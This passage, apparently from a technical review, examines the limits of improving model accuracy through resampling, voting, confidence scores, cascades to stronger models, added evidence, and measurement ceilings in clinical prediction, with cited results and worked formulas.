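Resampling exceeds the old ceiling, which is only 62% at 97% coverage. But the first attempt resolves most of the easy cases, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones and lower selective accuracy. When a wrong answer loses four points, answering raises the expected score only if confidence is above 80%. Accepted answers to the hard cases are right 68% of the time, so a single attempt gives the highest score.

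*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in short programming exercises. A program was accepted if it passed the exercise's standard tests, and a larger hidden set of tests showed whether it really worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some models' accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy. With a penalty of four for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared.

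The limit comes from the checker. A program that verifies mathematical proofs never accepts a wrong one, so extra attempts at a proof do no harm. Much of the effect that Stroebl and colleagues measured came from a subset of exercises with poor tests. For some model families, the error rate rose only slowly with more attempts, which they could not explain. Many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer was low.

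### Voting

A system without a checker can sample several answers and return the most common one. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over thousands of samples will almost always be wrong. If the wrong answers are scattered, a right answer with only 30% of the votes can win.

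They measured the effect on published samples from two small, older models. The first row uses 256 samples per question and the second 10,000.

| Model and mathematics test | One sample | Vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |

Voting captured about 30% of the possible gain in accuracy on the first test and 43% on the second. On MATH-500, it nearly stopped improving after 64 samples. Bay and Yearick conclude that the difficulty lies in recognising a right answer, not in generating one. These figures fit that conclusion, although some of the 88% may be lucky guesses, which a selector cannot pick out.

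Confidence scores can improve voting among sampled solutions. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 512 solutions to each problem and scored each one by the model's token probabilities. One version scored only the last 2,048 tokens of each solution, kept the most confident 10% of solutions and weighted their votes by confidence.

| Model and competition | One attempt | Plain vote | Vote among the top 10% |
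|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each competition has 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem. When every solution kept its vote, weighting votes by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in any of the 14 combinations of model and test. The large changes came from keeping only the most confident 10% of solutions, which lowers accuracy when those solutions share a mistake.

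Relying on the single most confident solution is riskier still. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), the same 256 solutions gave 79.6% accuracy with confidence-weighted voting and 73.9% when the system returned the top-scoring solution. Some methods get the confidence scores from a second model that reads every solution, which takes more compute. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) filtered out near-duplicate and defective solutions before that step, which cut total token use by 47% without reducing accuracy.

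A trained selector can do much better than voting on some tasks. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that one cut the rate of wrong selections from 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, counting only puzzles with both right and wrong samples. The task in Countdown is to combine given numbers to reach a target, so simple arithmetic can confirm an answer, whereas a diagnosis has no such simple check.

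### Why repeated self-checking stops helping

A model can also judge its own attempts. Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models each score 128 of their own attempts at mathematics, programming and puzzle questions, and average the scores over repeated rounds. Their best method, which scores random groups of four attempts together, still fell 14.3 points short of pass@128 on average.

To explain the gap, they take one wrong and one right attempt at the same question. If m is the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high, then

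m = m² + m(1 − m)

The paper treats the first term as bias and the second as variance. Averaging more rounds makes the order of each pair more consistent, so the variance shrinks. But if the model tends to prefer the wrong attempt, averaging pushes m towards 1 and makes the mistake permanent. Extrapolating to unlimited scoring, the paper estimates that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error.

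### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

A *cascade* runs a cheap model on every case and passes the least confident cases to a more expensive one. If the cheap model answers a share c with selective accuracy a₁, and the second model is right on a share a₂ of the rest, then

accuracy = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₂

cost per case = k₁ + (1 − c) × k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the costs of one answer from each model. The accuracy formula is the one for deferral to clinicians, with the stronger model in their place. Suppose the models cost 1 and 10 units, the cheap one answers half the cases with 80% accuracy, and the second is right on 70% of the others. The cascade is then 75% accurate and costs 6 units per case.

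The second model never sees the cases that the cheap model answers, so the errors among them are final. Even a perfect second model could raise accuracy only to

1 − c × (1 − a₁)

which is 90% in this example.

*Cheap When Confident* (2026) shows how much this limit can differ between models of similar accuracy. It tested Claude Haiku and Pixtral-12B on 40 multiple-choice questions about geometry diagrams. Both answered 67% to 69% correctly, but Haiku's confidence in its wrong answers was 0.70, while Pixtral's was 0.94. The last column is calculated from the formula above.

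| Model | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy with a perfect second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku | 40% | 86% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 63% | at most 75% | at most 84% |

Pixtral gave its highest confidence value to 63% of its answers, so a confidence threshold could send at most the other 37% to another model. A developer who needs 90% accuracy could use Haiku as the first model if it sent on more than 40% of the questions, but could not use Pixtral. However, the test is very small. At 40% coverage, Haiku answered only 16 questions, so each answer changes its measured accuracy by about six percentage points.

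A good confidence score for the first model is not enough if the second model fails on the same cases. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives how much a score gains over passing on cases at random, averaged over every possible share passed on:

gain = p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − ½)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies over all cases. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's score for predicting its own correctness, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for predicting the second model's correctness. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8 and an A₁ of 0.75, the gain is six points if the score carries no information about the second model's errors (A₂ = 0.5). If A₂ is also 0.75, the gain is two points, because the cases with low scores are hard for both models.

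Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. This does not show that they beat the most accurate model regardless of budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model added at most 0.43 points and brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons. With simulated scores that reflected only the current model's errors and had an AUROC of 0.9, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

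The second model can raise accuracy without being better overall if it makes different mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the strongest judge came first and deferred its least confident cases to weaker ones. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when it deferred 20% to 30% of cases and fell when it deferred more. For another type, deferring any cases made the results worse.

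### Adding information about the case

All the methods so far use the same record of the case. If the record lacks a blood test, more attempts or a larger model can produce only a guess at the result. More evidence can raise both base accuracy and coverage, as extra frames did in Ortiz's video test.

Gathering evidence does not always raise the ceiling. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) built a system that answers questions about images and, when its confidence in an answer is low, asks further questions about the same image. It releases the answer if enough of the replies support it, and otherwise abstains. This let three models answer up to 20% more questions without losing accuracy. But the system never changes an answer, so it improves the confidence estimate without raising the hindsight ceiling.

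Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, can supply facts the model doesn't know. It can also turn a right answer wrong if the document is outdated or concerns a different condition. A developer can run the same questions with and without retrieval and count how many answers it corrects and how many it spoils. The net change in accuracy can be small even when retrieval corrects many answers, if it spoils nearly as many.

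A clarifying question helps when someone can supply what is missing. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* (2026) tested four medical vision-language models on chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina, using damaged images, damaged text, and images paired with the wrong text. The system asks for clarification when the input is corrupted and abstains when the case itself is uncertain. A small network estimates reliability from the model's hidden states. With fewer than 500 labelled samples, it raised AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over entropy-based scores.

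That improvement is in how well the system sorts its cases, while the gain in correct answers depends on what happens after the reply. If 10% of inputs are damaged, and a clean copy raises accuracy on them from 30% to 70%, overall accuracy rises by four points. Asking about a case that is ambiguous even with a perfect scan would only take up the clinician's time.

### Do the measurements themselves set a limit?

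Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, argue that the recorded variables often limit clinical prediction more than the choice of model does. They work with *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Take every possible rule for flagging patients from the recorded variables, and let κ be the largest difference any rule achieves between the share of ill patients it flags and the share of healthy ones. Then

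highest balanced accuracy = (1 + κ)/2

If the best rule based on the recorded variables flags 80% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, κ is 0.5 and the limit is 75%. A more elaborate model using the same variables cannot exceed this limit, because it is also a rule based on those variables. A new measurement can raise κ and therefore the limit.

This part of the argument is sound, but estimating the limit from data is harder. Chowdhury and colleagues train a model to predict each patient's probability η of being ill, giving the ill and healthy groups equal weight. They estimate κ as the average of |2η − 1| over patients not used in training, then compare the resulting ceiling with the best balanced accuracy among their models.

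| Prediction task | Records | Estimated ceiling | Best achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 99,343 | 62.25% | 62.23% |
| Diabetes, from a telephone survey | 253,680 | 75.22% | 75.18% |
| High long-term blood sugar, from questions and measurements | 10,219 | 76.23% | 75.41% |

They conclude that the first two tasks have almost no room for a better model. But the estimated ceiling is the average of the larger of η and 1 − η, which is the model's average confidence. The gap in the table is therefore average confidence minus accuracy. Any well-calibrated model has a gap near zero, even if it ignores half of the useful information.

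In Chowdhury and colleagues' own results on readmission, logistic regression reached 60.16% against its own estimated ceiling of 60.55%, so it too appeared to have almost no room to improve. But gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached 62.23% with the same variables. The researchers acknowledge that a model that fits poorly gives too low a ceiling, and call the readmission figure a lower bound.

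One reply to the worry about circularity is that some models have gaps as large as 19 points. The neural network with the 19-point gap ranked patients almost as well as gradient boosting did, with an AUROC of 0.839 against 0.842. Its low balanced accuracy probably came from a decision cut-off that didn't suit a rare condition, so the gap is weak evidence that the method detects unused information.

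The evidence for adding measurements is stronger. In the blood-sugar data, the models predicted a blood marker of diabetes without using any other blood-sugar measurements. The estimated ceiling was 71.1% with questionnaire answers alone and 71.5% with physical and laboratory measurements alone. With both, the best model achieved 75.4%, about four points above either estimate. Neither type of data was better than the other, so the benefit came from combining them.

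Repeating a noisy measurement should also help. Chowdhury and colleagues derive a formula for this, assuming that readings follow bell curves and have independent errors. Suppose error accounts for half the variation in single readings among patients with the same diagnosis, and an error-free reading would allow 95% balanced accuracy. The formula then gives 88% for one reading, 91% for two and 93% for four. They have not tested it on real patients, and it would fail for a badly adjusted device that makes the same error every time.

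The limit also applies only when the model decides every case. A system that abstains on cases the measurements separate poorly can exceed the limit on the cases it answers.

### A better score or a better base model?

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between improving the confidence score and improving the answers. The table shows coverage at a 90% accuracy target, based on the earlier bell-curve illustration. The top left entry is for a model with 60% accuracy and a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.75.

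| Base accuracy | AUROC 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Hindsight ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 24% | 37% | 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 27% | 43% | 56% | 66% | 78% |
| 80% | 59% | 70% | 79% | 84% | 89% |

From that starting point, raising base accuracy by ten points increases coverage to 27%, compared with 24% from raising AUROC by 0.05. Improving the confidence score alone cannot take coverage above 67%. A base model with 90% accuracy would meet the target while answering every case, without a confidence score.

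With a stricter accuracy target, improving the confidence score helps more than improving the base model. If the target is 99%, raising the base model's accuracy from 60% to 80% while AUROC stays at 0.75 lets the system answer only about 0.4% of questions. Keeping the base model at 60% and raising AUROC to 0.90 lets it answer 9%. A better base model makes fewer errors, but with the weaker score, the remaining errors are still mixed in with the most confident answers.

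The table also assumes that a new base model leaves AUROC unchanged, which may not hold. For example, voting removes the scattered errors that disagreement between samples would have revealed, and leaves the consistent ones. If base accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.70, coverage at the 90% target rises from 11% to only 13%, compared with 27% if AUROC had stayed at 0.75. A developer who changes how the system produces its answers therefore has to measure the ranking again on labelled cases before deciding how many answers to release.
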